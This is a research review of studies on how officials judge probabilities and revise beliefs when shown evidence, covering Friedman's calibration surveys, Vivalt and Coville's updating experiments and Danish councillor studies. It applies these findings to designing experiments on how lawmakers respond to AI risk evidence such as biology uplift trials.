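The average Brier score was 0.280. About 68% of participants scored worse than 0.250, the score they would have received by answering 50% to every question. Random guessing would be expected to beat 16% of them. The statements that officials rated as more probable were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but their overconfidence more or less cancelled it out. Friedman calculates that 96% would have improved their scores by moving every estimate closer to 50%.

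The score of 0.280 partly reflects how hard the questions were, and people generally look more overconfident on hard questions. Comparisons with other groups help with this only when those groups answered the same questions. Friedman has one such group, 775 people recruited online who took the same survey as one National War College class. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study with thousands of volunteers, used different questions. The table shows how often statements were true at two levels of stated probability.

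| Stated probability | Officials | Online participants | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

Officials were about as overconfident as the online participants. The pattern appeared in all nineteen classes, among civilians and officers, and among men and women. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), Friedman has found similar overconfidence in undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals.

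Officials do less badly in studies of their written work. Friedman cites Mandel and Barnes, who analysed 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found them too cautious. Miller examined 199 American intelligence judgments about nuclear proliferation and found overconfidence that shrank over time. Intelligence reports take weeks and pass through several reviewers, whereas the survey questions took seconds each. Friedman therefore treats the survey results as a measure of intuition, and suggests that organisations may reduce their members' overconfidence or even overcorrect it. The survey results probably apply better to a legislator reacting to a briefing on AI than to a regulator's formal assessment of AI risk.

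### Two minutes of information

Friedman also built experiments into the surveys. In one, 689 randomly chosen participants first read an account of how earlier classes had done, with a graph of their calibration and an explanation that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. Reading it took about two minutes on average. The other 643 participants answered the questions without reading it.

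The informed group had a better average Brier score than the control group, 0.274 against 0.291. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and far too large to be due to chance. The information improved scores mainly by making people more cautious. Their estimates were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 in the control group. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this change.

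The improvement is impressive for two minutes of advice, but the informed group still did worse than people who answered 50% to every question. Advice to be less certain also helps only people who are too certain, and the Canadian analysts would have done worse if they had followed it. Each participant took only one survey, so Friedman could not tell whether the effect lasted. He also notes that officials in a classroom may be unusually receptive to teaching.

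### The direction of the question

The officials made larger errors on statements they thought likely than on statements they thought unlikely. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, a gap of 33 points, while statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points. This suggests that the officials tend to believe false statements, but it could also be that the survey happened to contain many false statements that sounded plausible.

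Friedman wrote two opposite versions of each of 280 questions and randomly assigned officials to answer one or the other. For example, some officials gave the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others gave the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. One of these must be true unless there was an exact tie, so the average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%. They added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

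Friedman offers two explanations. People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, and they also tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Either tendency could also distort judgments outside a survey. In 2002, American analysts concentrated on whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the evidence also supported the correct explanation, that Iraq was using them for conventional rockets. Friedman recommends asking about several explanations at once, so that the question doesn't favour any one of them.

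### Words or numbers

Officials often express probability in words, which readers don't always interpret as the writer intended. When the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the plan that became the Bay of Pigs invasion, they privately put its chances at about 30%. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the Chiefs told President Kennedy in their written report only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as favourable. The report's author had expected readers to understand the phrase as "not too good".

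Many organisations try to solve this with an official list of probability terms, but the lists can be poor. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found that people understood the terms then used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence less well than terms chosen using evidence of how readers interpret them.

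Friedman checked whether the overconfidence came from asking officials for unfamiliar numbers. In four of the surveys, a randomly chosen group of officials instead picked from seven terms running from "remote" to "almost certain". Statements they called almost certain were false 32% of the time, and statements they called remote were true 12% of the time. So officials were still overconfident, and still leaned towards believing false statements, when they used words.

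*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) provides better evidence on whether numbers or words are more accurate. In the experiment, 208 officials studying at the National War College and 1,561 people recruited online judged 35 statements, using either percentages or the seven terms. To compare the formats, the researchers gave each term the average number that participants attached to it on that question, and rounded the numerical answers in the same way. The officials who answered in numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who answered in words. With other ways of converting the words, the gap was 6% to 11%.

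The difference came from people giving extreme answers when they could choose any number, and it was concentrated among the weakest participants. Among the better-scoring half of the officials, the results for numbers and words were statistically indistinguishable. Friedman and colleagues therefore think training could remove most of the problem.

### Numbers and support for risky action

Critics of numerical estimates also worry that a figure may look more scientific than it is and encourage a leader to gamble on it. A 2007 American intelligence estimate left out numbers to avoid implying more rigour than intended.

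Friedman and colleagues tested the idea with vignettes about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Half the participants read the chances in words and half in percentages. In one version of the hostage vignette, analysts thought it "likely" (or 65% likely) that the hostages were at a compound in Syria, and "very likely" (or 80% likely) that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there. Participants then rated their support for the mission and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

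Numerical probabilities did not increase average support for action in any group. Among 1,458 online participants, they lowered support by an average of 0.45 points. Among the 208 War College officials, the average drop was only 0.10, which could easily be chance ($p=0.49$). The officials' only significant result across nine vignettes was a 0.92-point drop for the hostage vignette with middling odds, which is weak evidence on its own. But when 199 students at Air University, the US Air Force's college, read only that vignette, numbers lowered their average support for action from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11.

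The finding holds up well against its critics, but the claim that numbers make officials more cautious rests largely on one story about hostages. The reason for the caution is also unclear. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether numbers encourage more careful thought about risk or simply put people off, and there are at least two other possibilities.

- The words and numbers may not have meant the same thing to readers. The vignette's "unlikely" chance of harming civilians became 35% in the numerical version, but an earlier review of how people use such terms put "unlikely" at about 16%. The officials who read numbers may have thought they were looking at a more dangerous mission. That would be a failure of information equivalence.
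- Numbers can be multiplied. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of saving them if they are make a 52% chance of success. "Likely" and "very likely" sound better than that.

If percentages make people wary of a proposed action, a numerical forecast might reduce officials' support both for releasing a powerful AI model and for passing a strict law against one. An experiment on forecast format should therefore include both decisions.

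### Asking officials about AI

An experiment on AI risk evidence should usually ask officials for numbers, even though numerical answers show more overconfidence, because verbal answers can miss changes in belief. On a scale of seven equal terms, "remote" covers everything from 0% to 14%. An official who moves from 4% to 12% after reading an incident report has tripled the estimate but would still choose the same word. How far officials' beliefs should move in response to evidence is a separate question, which also requires numerical estimates from before and after they see it.

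Researchers should also randomly assign officials to opposite versions of each question. Suppose one group gives a 62% chance that a company will report another serious AI incident within a year, and another group gives a 48% chance that no company will. The second answer implies a 52% chance of a reported incident, so each group overstates the outcome it was asked about. The midpoint, 57%, is a fairer estimate of what officials think. The problem mostly disappears if researchers only want to compare officials who saw some evidence with officials who didn't, since the wording raises both groups' answers by about the same amount. It matters a great deal if a headline will report that officials put the chance of an AI disaster at 62%.

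Asking about opposite statements is one of several ways to vary a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which half the AI researchers estimated how likely a milestone was by a given year, and the other half estimated the year by which it would reach a given probability. The same split would suit experiments with officials.

The survey should also include AI questions with known answers. For example, officials could estimate the probability that OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face before Hugging Face did, which is false. With a few dozen such statements, researchers could measure how often the ones a group rates 90% likely are true, and whether AI specialists are better calibrated. They could also test the two-minute lesson on this subject by giving it to a random half of participants before they see the evidence. The questions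 would need to be hard to answer with a quick search during the survey. Friedman simply told participants not to look up the answers.

### Risks that nobody can score in time

Experiments can ask officials about next year's AI systems as well as questions with known answers, because the results will arrive soon enough to check their judgments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts of scores on AI tests with the actual scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecasts were 20 points too low.

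Researchers can't check officials' accuracy on the questions that matter most to policy. Nobody will know until 2100 whether a catastrophe happens by 2100, and even if none does, its probability could have been 1% or 20%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from the publication AI as Normal Technology, argues that such estimates have no adequate basis, because human extinction caused by AI is too unlike past events to estimate from their frequency and no theory is good enough to derive a probability from. It concludes that the estimates lack the justification that legitimate policymaking needs. This is a serious objection to writing a forecast into law, but a weaker one to asking officials for their own estimates, because researchers who ask want to know what officials believe, and officials will act on their beliefs whether or not those beliefs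 are justified.

One approach is to find out who is accurate on short-run questions and give their long-run estimates more weight. A 2022 tournament tested this with 169 participants, including experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The organisers have now scored 38 of its 172 questions, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks, such as extinction, were all close to zero.

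The participants also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Officials' tendency to believe that statements are true would push them towards the opposite error, so that tendency alone can't predict which way they will be wrong about AI. However, all four questions covered AI progress in the same three years, so one surprise could explain all four results.

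The Brier score also barely penalizes errors about very small probabilities. If an event really has a 1% chance, someone who says 5% worsens their average score by only $(0.05-0.01)^2=0.0016$. Someone who says 70% about a coin toss worsens it by 0.04, which is 25 times as much. For a disaster that would kill millions, the difference between 1% and 5% could decide whether an expensive safeguard is worth having. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a question set in which half are coin tosses and half are rare events with a 5% chance. Perfect foresight about every rare event would improve the overall score by less than 0.024. Researchers who care about rare events can use a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes calling an event nearly impossible if it then happens, but they still need enough rare events to score.

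Estimates of the chance of human extinction can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey linked to the tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the organisers showed members of the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the drop, and officials who have thought about the subject may give more consistent answers. But a researcher who asks officials about AI catastrophe in only one format can't tell whether their answers reflect what they believe or how the question was asked.

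Some tests of officials' probability judgments don't require waiting for the outcome. An official's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 shouldn't be higher than their estimate for 2100. Their estimates that it will and won't happen should add up to 100%, and they should support a rule equally whether the risk is described as "1 in 50" or "2%". If officials fail these tests, their judgments can't all be right. Passing doesn't prove that their estimates are accurate, since a person can be consistent about a risk and wrong about its size.

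## How officials revise their beliefs when shown evidence

An official whose first estimate of a risk is far off can still reach a sensible view by revising it well as evidence comes in. To see whether officials do this, a researcher has to record each official's belief before and after seeing a result, and needs a standard for how far the belief should have moved.

### Comparing people with Bayes' rule

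The researcher first asks for each participant's prior, which is what they believe before seeing the evidence. Participants spread 100% across the possible answers instead of giving a single best guess. If the question is how much a programme will raise school enrolment, someone might put 20% on a rise of 2 points, 40% on 3 points and the rest on other values. The researcher then shows participants a result whose details vary at random between them, and asks them to spread 100% again to give their posterior.

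Bayes' rule, the standard way in probability theory to combine old beliefs with new evidence, gives the posterior that each person should have reached from their own prior. The arithmetic is simple if the prior and the error in the result both follow bell curves. Call the prior's average $\mu_0$ and its variance, a measure of spread, $v_0^2$. The new study reports an effect $Y$ with variance $v_1^2$, which is small for a precise study and large for an imprecise one. The weight on the new evidence, $k$, and the new average, $\mu_1$, are

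$$k=\frac{v_0^2}{v_0^2+v_1^2}, \qquad \mu_1=\mu_0+k\,(Y-\mu_0)$$

Suppose an official expects the programme to raise enrolment by 3 points, with a prior variance of 4, so they are about 95% sure that the effect lies between −1 and 7. A study then reports an effect of 5. If the study's variance is also 4, $k$ is 0.5 and the official should move halfway, to 4. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 12, $k$ is 0.25 and the official should move to 3.5. An official who treats that variance as 6 instead of 12 gets a $k$ of 0.4 and moves to 3.8.

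That official also ends up too confident. The correct posterior variance is $v_0^2v_1^2/(v_0^2+v_1^2)$, which is 3 here, but the official's is 2.4 because they misread the study's precision.

In an experiment, the researcher calculates $k$ from how far a person's estimate moves. Someone who moves from 3 to 4.2 after seeing a result of 5 has a $k$ of 0.6, which the researcher compares with the $k$ that Bayes' rule gives for that person's prior. This comparison requires the full prior, not just the best guess. Two officials may both expect 3 points, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 4. If they see the same result of 5 from a study with a variance of 4, the more certain official should move only to 3.4 and the less certain one to 4. A researcher who had asked only for best guesses might mistake the more certain official's smaller change for stubbornness.

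Bayes' rule is a standard only for how people revise their beliefs, so someone who starts from an absurd prior can follow it perfectly and still be badly wrong. If the researcher decides at random whether a participant sees a result that is better or worse than they expected, a difference in the average $k$ of the two groups must come from the result.

### Good news and imprecise news

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, used this design on 400 people, most of whom they met at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, defined as programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff in national governments. Another 40% were practitioners, mainly operational staff of the banks and aid agencies, and the rest were researchers. The policymakers were not senior officials,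 but people like them often write the briefings that ministers read.

Participants considered two imagined programmes, one paying families to send their children to school and one providing school meals, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled. For each programme, they said what effect they expected and then saw the results of two imagined studies. For a random half of participants, one result was 2 points above their own expectation and the other 1 point below, so the news was good on balance. For the rest, one result was 2 points below and the other 1 point above. Some participants saw no confidence intervals, while others saw intervals extending 2 or 3 points either side of each result. Vivalt and Coville described the studies as replications so that participants wouldn't discount a result because it came from a different setting.

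At the start, policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they reported knowing less about such programmes. The policymakers' average guesses were spread much like the results of 36 real studies of cash payments, so as a group they weren't obviously too optimistic. But individual policymakers were probably too sure of their own guesses, like the officers and diplomats in Friedman's surveys.

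Vivalt and Coville tested for two biases, asymmetric optimism (updating more on good news than on equally bad news) and variance neglect (giving too little weight to how precise a result is). The evidence for asymmetric optimism is fairly good. Good news raised the average $k$ by 0.17 among people whose $k$ was between −0.5 and 1.5. But when they kept only values between 0 and 1, the difference fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant.

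The evidence for variance neglect among these participants is weaker. Only one of the three versions of the main test gave a significant result, and one of the others gave a result in the opposite direction. Vivalt and Coville also estimated how far each participant misjudged the precision of the results. The median participant acted as if a result's variance were about 1 lower than it was. That is a large error, since a result with a 95% interval of 3 points either way has a variance of about 2.3.

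The measurement is part of the problem. Only 55% of participants' $k$ values were between 0 and 1, though all of them would be if people's updated beliefs were any weighted average of their prior and the evidence. The two results each participant saw averaged only about half a point above or below their prior, so someone who moved a slider a quarter of a point too far could change their $k$ by 0.5. A larger gap between the prior and the evidence would have given less noisy values, though participants might have found a very surprising result less believable.

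To estimate how much the biases matter in practice, Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant reading six new studies, about as many as exist on a typical topic in development economics. This person would expect an effect of 4.5 points, whereas someone following Bayes' rule from the same prior would expect 4.1. Their 95% interval would be 2.2 points wide, instead of the 3.2 points under Bayes' rule. In the simulation, the errors persisted even after nearly 50 studies. Vivalt and Coville caution against relying too heavily on these numbers, which depend on the prior and on what the new studies find.

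Policymakers, practitioners and researchers did not differ significantly in bias, either from one another or from a separate sample of online workers. The paper suggests that the groups disagree about programmes because they have seen different evidence, and that they learn from evidence in much the same way. That may be right, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The median policymaker read results as 0.52 points better than they were and the median researcher as 0.18 points better, and with about 80 policymakers a gap of that size can't be told apart from chance.

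Vivalt and Coville also showed 308 participants real results on cash payments and school meals and asked them to divide a small fund between the two programmes and further research, promising to carry out one randomly chosen answer. Participants who saw results one point higher for cash payments gave that programme 7.1 percentage points more of the fund. Those who saw wide confidence intervals gave cash payments 8.4 points less and research 5.7 points more. So people who underweight precision when they state their beliefs still take it into account when they allocate money. But participants gave about as much extra money for a higher result when it was imprecise as when it was precise.

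### Ways of showing precision

If officials give too little weight to precision, researchers might be able to present it in a form that is easier to use. Vivalt and Coville tested this on 877 online workers. The workers guessed a programme's effect, then could spend tokens to see another study's result before guessing again for a bonus. A more precise result is worth more tokens.

Someone following Bayes' rule would have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise study. Workers paid 22 when they saw its 95% confidence interval and 26 when they saw its sample size. The least precise study was worth about 5 tokens, but workers paid 17 when they saw the interval and 15 when they saw the sample size. Workers therefore priced studies more accurately from sample sizes, though their prices were still far from correct. They would also pay more for a study with a 99% interval than for the same study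 with a 95% interval, even though both intervals describe the same precision. They seem to have taken the higher percentage as a sign of quality.

Officials may not react as online workers did. *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline* (Vivalt, 2025) summarises a more recent experiment in which 156 policy professionals chose between programmes backed by different kinds of evidence. On average, they would accept an estimated effect 6.7 points lower if the evidence came from their own country instead of another region, and 3.1 points lower if a local expert recommended the programme. Government policymakers would give up only 1.2 points, a figure indistinguishable from zero, to narrow the interval around the estimate from 10 points either way to 1, while practitioners would give up 5.1 points. The policymakers seem to have cared more about where the evidence came from and whether a local expert recommended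 the programme than about precision, although the estimates for this group are rough.

### Misreading a table

Vivalt and Coville showed their results as simple bar charts, which participants were unlikely to misread. Outside experiments, officials often get evidence in tables that are harder to read. An official who misreads a table can revise their beliefs in the wrong direction, however well they weigh new evidence.

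Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Some read about a trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More users than non-users got better, but their recovery rate was lower (75% against 84%), so the trial suggests that the cream does harm. Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as the results of a study on whether raising the minimum wage increases or reduces the incomes of the poor. For each topic, the researchers swapped the labels on the numbers for a random half of participants, so that the data supported the opposite conclusion.

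About 65% of participants read the skin cream table correctly, but only 45% read the minimum wage table correctly, which is worse than guessing. Banuri and colleagues take the gap as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information so that it agrees with what one already thinks. Some of the gap may instead come from a difference in wording, because the skin cream text explained why the patients had to be compared with people who hadn't used the cream, and the minimum wage text had no similar explanation.

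Better evidence of bias comes from comparing participants with different politics. Earlier research suggests that people who want more equal incomes will tend to favour a minimum wage. When the data showed that it hurt the poor, participants at the egalitarian end of a ten-point scale were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read the table correctly than those in the middle. When the data showed that it helped, participants at the least egalitarian end were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly than those in the middle. Political views made no detectable difference to how people read the skin cream table. These effects are modest, so politics explains only part of why participants did so badly on the minimum wage table.

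The same staff also chose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would certainly save 4,000, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% when they described them as deaths. The "lives saved" version left out that the people not saved would die, so the two descriptions weren't fully equivalent, but that small omission can hardly account for a 43-point difference.

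Banuri and colleagues then tested whether discussion would help. At a retreat, 81 of the British department's economists answered a set of the questions alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the tables rose by 12%, but the difference between answers to the "saved" and "die" versions didn't shrink. One partner can show the other the right answer to a table, but the choice of treatment is a matter of preference, and two people swayed by the same wording have no reason to correct each other. Practice could also explain the improvement on the tables, since everyone had already seen them that morning.

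### Politicians and unwelcome evidence

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) gave tables of evidence to 954 Danish city councillors. One table showed how many parents were satisfied or dissatisfied with each of two schools, and the school with more satisfied parents had the lower rate of satisfaction. Some versions called the schools A and B, while others labelled one public and the other private, a distinction that Danish politicians often argue about. Earlier in the survey, the researchers had asked the councillors whether they preferred public or private services.

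When the schools or suppliers had neutral names, about three-quarters of councillors picked the better performer, and their politics made no difference. When the names were replaced with public and private labels, councillors whose views most strongly agreed with the data were right an estimated 84% to 98% of the time, depending on the table, while those whose views most strongly disagreed were right only 38% to 61% of the time. The results with neutral names rule out the possibility that one political side is simply worse at arithmetic.

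Psychologists call this pattern motivated reasoning, meaning that people process information to reach the conclusion they want. But a councillor who has seen many good public schools may also reasonably keep believing that the public school is better after reading one small survey favouring a private one, because by Bayes' rule weak evidence should barely change a firm prior. Baekgaard and colleagues think this explanation is less likely because they told the councillors to judge from the table alone.

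In one experiment, councillors saw one, three or five rows of data on public and private rehabilitation services, with every row favouring the same provider. Five rows should move even a firm believer further than one. But when the private provider was better, the gap in correct readings between councillors who liked the result and those who disliked it grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. This was mainly because councillors who already agreed with the data got better at reading it, while the others hardly changed. When the public provider was better, the gap grew by a similar amount, but the growth was not statistically significant.

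That is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule, but it could come from overload rather than wishful thinking. A busy councillor facing twenty numbers may just look at the labels and pick the one they trust. A shorter table in a briefing would help an overwhelmed councillor but do little for one who is defending a position.

*Motivated reasoning and policy information* (Christensen and Moynihan, 2020) examined how having to justify an answer affects councillors' judgement of evidence. Some councillors were told that they would have to write an argument for their answer, suitable for a discussion with someone who disagreed. Without this requirement, the chance of a correct answer ranged from 57% for councillors who most disliked the result to 92% for those who most liked it, a gap of 35 points. With the requirement, it ranged from 44% to 98%, a gap of 54 points. The Danish public seemed to react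 the opposite way. Their gap shrank from 51 points to 34, but that change was only marginally significant and disappeared when the analysis included inattentive respondents.

In a separate test, politicians who had to justify their answers spent 21% longer looking at the information, apparently using the extra effort to build a case. The effect appeared among councillors with at least five years in office but not among those elected in the previous year. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn on the job to defend their positions. However, they didn't design the study to test this, and councillors who have won several elections may differ from newcomers in other ways.

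These two articles provide less independent evidence than they seem to. The table results in both come from surveys sent to all 2,445 Danish councillors in November 2014, and the research teams overlap, so the results almost certainly describe the same people. Local councillors may also care less about appearing consistent than members of a national parliament do. The findings still suggest that a public hearing is a poor place to find out what legislators have learned from a report on AI, because they have to defend their views in front of opponents.

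### An experiment on AI evidence

One suitable kind of evidence about AI is the uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people do something they couldn't otherwise do. Researchers often run these studies on dangerous tasks, because a model that lets a beginner do an expert's work could enable more people to build a weapon.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together stand in for making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the strongest AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42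 times as high with AI as without it (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models may therefore have helped somewhat or made no difference, but they probably didn't triple the success rate.

An official might think AI triples a beginner's chance of success and be 95% sure that the true ratio is between 1 and 9. On a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving count as equal steps, the official's prior variance is about 0.31 and the variance of the trial's estimate is about 0.10. This makes $k$, the weight given to the trial, 0.75, so the official should lower their estimate from 3 to about 1.7. A colleague who thinks AI makes no difference, with a 95% range from 0.5 to 2, has a $k$ of 0.55 and should raise their estimate from 1 to about 1.2. Because the trial should reassure the official and slightly worry the colleague, a survey that asked only whether it made people "more concerned" would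 average the two changes and might find no effect.

Vivalt and Coville could vary their evidence freely because it was openly hypothetical. Changing a real trial's numbers would be deceptive, but researchers can randomly vary which true finding officials read first. Some could first see the completion rates, which slightly favour the internet-only group. Others could start with the cell culture task, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the summary from the trial's organisers, Active Site, reports both no statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure and a positive trend overall. The officials should see all the results after they answer.

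An experiment on AI risk evidence would need to present precision differently from the World Bank experiment. A sample of 153 people is large for this field, where earlier hands-on studies had ten people or fewer. But only nine people finished the core tasks, so the comparison is very imprecise. An official who reads "153 participants" may trust the completion rates far too much. "Four people out of 77 against five out of 76" would probably convey the imprecision better than either a sample size or a confidence interval, and a researcher could test this by assigning the three formats at random.

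The participants used models from mid-2025, which stronger ones have since replaced. An official might accept the trial's results completely and still consider them weak evidence about today's systems. In the formula, this extra doubt adds to the variance of the new evidence and makes $k$ smaller, so a small revision may be reasonable. Researchers can account for this by asking officials for two estimates before and after they see the results, one for the models the participants used and one for current models. Officials who revise only the first estimate have judged the evidence to be out of date. Those who revise neither have probably ignored it.

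Officials also receive different kinds of evidence about the same risk, and these can conflict. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet nobody knew whether a beginner could use that ability to do laboratory work. A researcher could show officials this test score and the results of a trial with beginners, in random order. Someone following Bayes' rule would end with the same belief either way. If officials who read the score last end up much more worried than those who read it first, whoever decides the order of a briefing has too much influence over what officials believe.

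Some officials may accept a finding and then decide it doesn't matter. Christensen and Moynihan describe earlier research in which left-leaning politicians, who normally ranked pupils' well-being above academic results, reversed that order when public schools did better academically. Researchers who test AI models guard against something similar by setting a threshold in advance. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team from Amazon and its partners, defined beforehand what would count as a material increase in a non-expert's ability to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. They confirmed such an increase only in the radiological domain.

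Officials could also commit to a threshold in advance. Before showing any evidence, a researcher would ask a random half of them what ratio would lead them to support compulsory testing of new models. After seeing the evidence, all of them would say whether they support it. If officials who named a threshold follow the evidence more closely than the rest, committing in advance helps. If they see a result above their own threshold and still say no, the researcher will know they moved it. The Danish results on justification suggest that a public commitment could make politicians less willing to change their minds, so the answers should probably stay private.

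### Good news about a danger

In the World Bank experiment, a bigger effect was better because people generally want children in school. A bigger uplift from an AI model isn't always better. If a model makes beginners much better at laboratory work, a company selling it to medical students would welcome the result, but it would alarm someone worried about bioweapons. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies improvement, and notes that safety researchers and researchers on human performance use it differently.

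It is hard to predict how asymmetric optimism would carry over to AI, because its cause is unclear. Vivalt and Coville's participants may have revised their beliefs more after good news because they hoped children would benefit. In that case, officials should accept reassuring AI results more readily than alarming ones. Participants may instead have been drawn to large effects for their own sake, which would make an alarming result more persuasive. Or they may have wanted the programmes they work on to look successful. An official who has spent two years on an AI safety bill might then welcome evidence that AI is dangerous, because it would show that the bill was necessary, while a company leader who wants to release a model might prefer evidence that it is safe.

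An experiment can separate these explanations. The researcher would describe the same laboratory tasks to a random half of officials as training for vaccine research, and to the rest as steps an attacker would have to master. Separately, each official would see a result above or below their own prior estimate. If hope drives the asymmetry, officials will revise their beliefs more after high results in the vaccine version and after low results in the attacker version. If they are drawn to large effects, they will revise more after high results in both. If they favour results that suit their position, the pattern in the attacker version will depend on whether they already supported regulation, so the survey has to ask about that before they read anything.

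The two descriptions would change more than whether officials welcome the result. Officials may also imagine attackers as more determined than students and expect them to gain more from AI. That is another reason to measure each person's prior after they read the description and before they see the result, so that the prior will reflect any difference in expectations.

An official may have good reason to treat alarming and reassuring results differently when deciding what to do. Missing a real danger could kill many people, while testing a harmless model takes some money and time. Someone who lowers their estimate of the risk exactly as Bayes' rule requires can still want the tests, because even the lower risk seems too high. Researchers should therefore ask about beliefs and support for a rule separately. Otherwise, they could wrongly conclude that an official who supports testing as strongly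 after a reassuring trial as before it has not learned from the result.

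## Field experiments: whether information changes what lawmakers do

Asking officials separately about their beliefs and their support for a rule still yields only their answers. An official who says that a trial changed their mind may never act on it. Field experiments avoid this problem by using records of what officials did.

Some of the actions that field experiments record require more of an official than others. Opening a link takes a second and commits nobody to anything, attending a webinar takes an hour, and cosponsoring a bill publicly attaches a legislator's name to it. A vote matters even more, but it is often a poor outcome to measure because many bills never get one and others pass without opposition. Of the sixteen bills that Zelizer (2018) followed through a state house in *Legislating while Learning*, six reached the floor and only one drew any votes against.

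### Emails about AI to every state legislator

The main field experiment on AI policy dates from late 2021. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, worked with a think tank that specialises in AI to email more than 7,300 offices, covering every state legislator in the United States. Each office received one of six emails, which combined three kinds of content with two frames. The content was one of the following:

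- A narrative, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.
- Expert information, a more neutral and factual account with fact sheets.
- Background on the think tank with a link to its website, which served as the control.

One frame emphasised technological competition and the other ethics. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone clicked through to the further material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

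Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and narratives raised it by 34%. The gap is too small to show that narratives work better, and Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two were equally effective. The choice of frame made no difference either, and they add in a later article that this held for both parties. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff 2022), an earlier study of federal policy documents and public debate, found that concern about economic innovation and geopolitical competition partly absorbed discussion of ethics. The email results suggest that a lack of interest among state legislators isn't the reason.

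A click shows that someone in the office, quite possibly an aide, found the email interesting enough to open a link, but not that anyone read the page, believed it or thought differently about a bill afterwards. The two percentages are also relative increases, so 34% could describe a rise from about 3% of offices to 4% or from about 30% to 40%. Offices in the control group could click through to an organisation's website, while the others could open a story or a fact sheet, which many people would find more tempting whatever they thought of AI. Webinar registration is a fairer comparison because the event was the same whichever email an office had received.

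A click also doesn't show that the office learned something true. The arrest of Robert Williams proves that facial recognition can fail badly, but one case is little evidence of how often it does. A legislator who reads only that story could estimate the risk less accurately than one who deleted the email without reading it.

Stories seem to attract attention on other subjects too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails. The researchers wrote to policymakers they had already identified as champions of the issue, so these trials are weaker evidence about lawmakers with no prior interest.

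Offices in more professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions, engaged more with the AI emails. So did offices in states with less experience of AI legislation. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the fewest resources may need the information most but are the least likely to open the emails.

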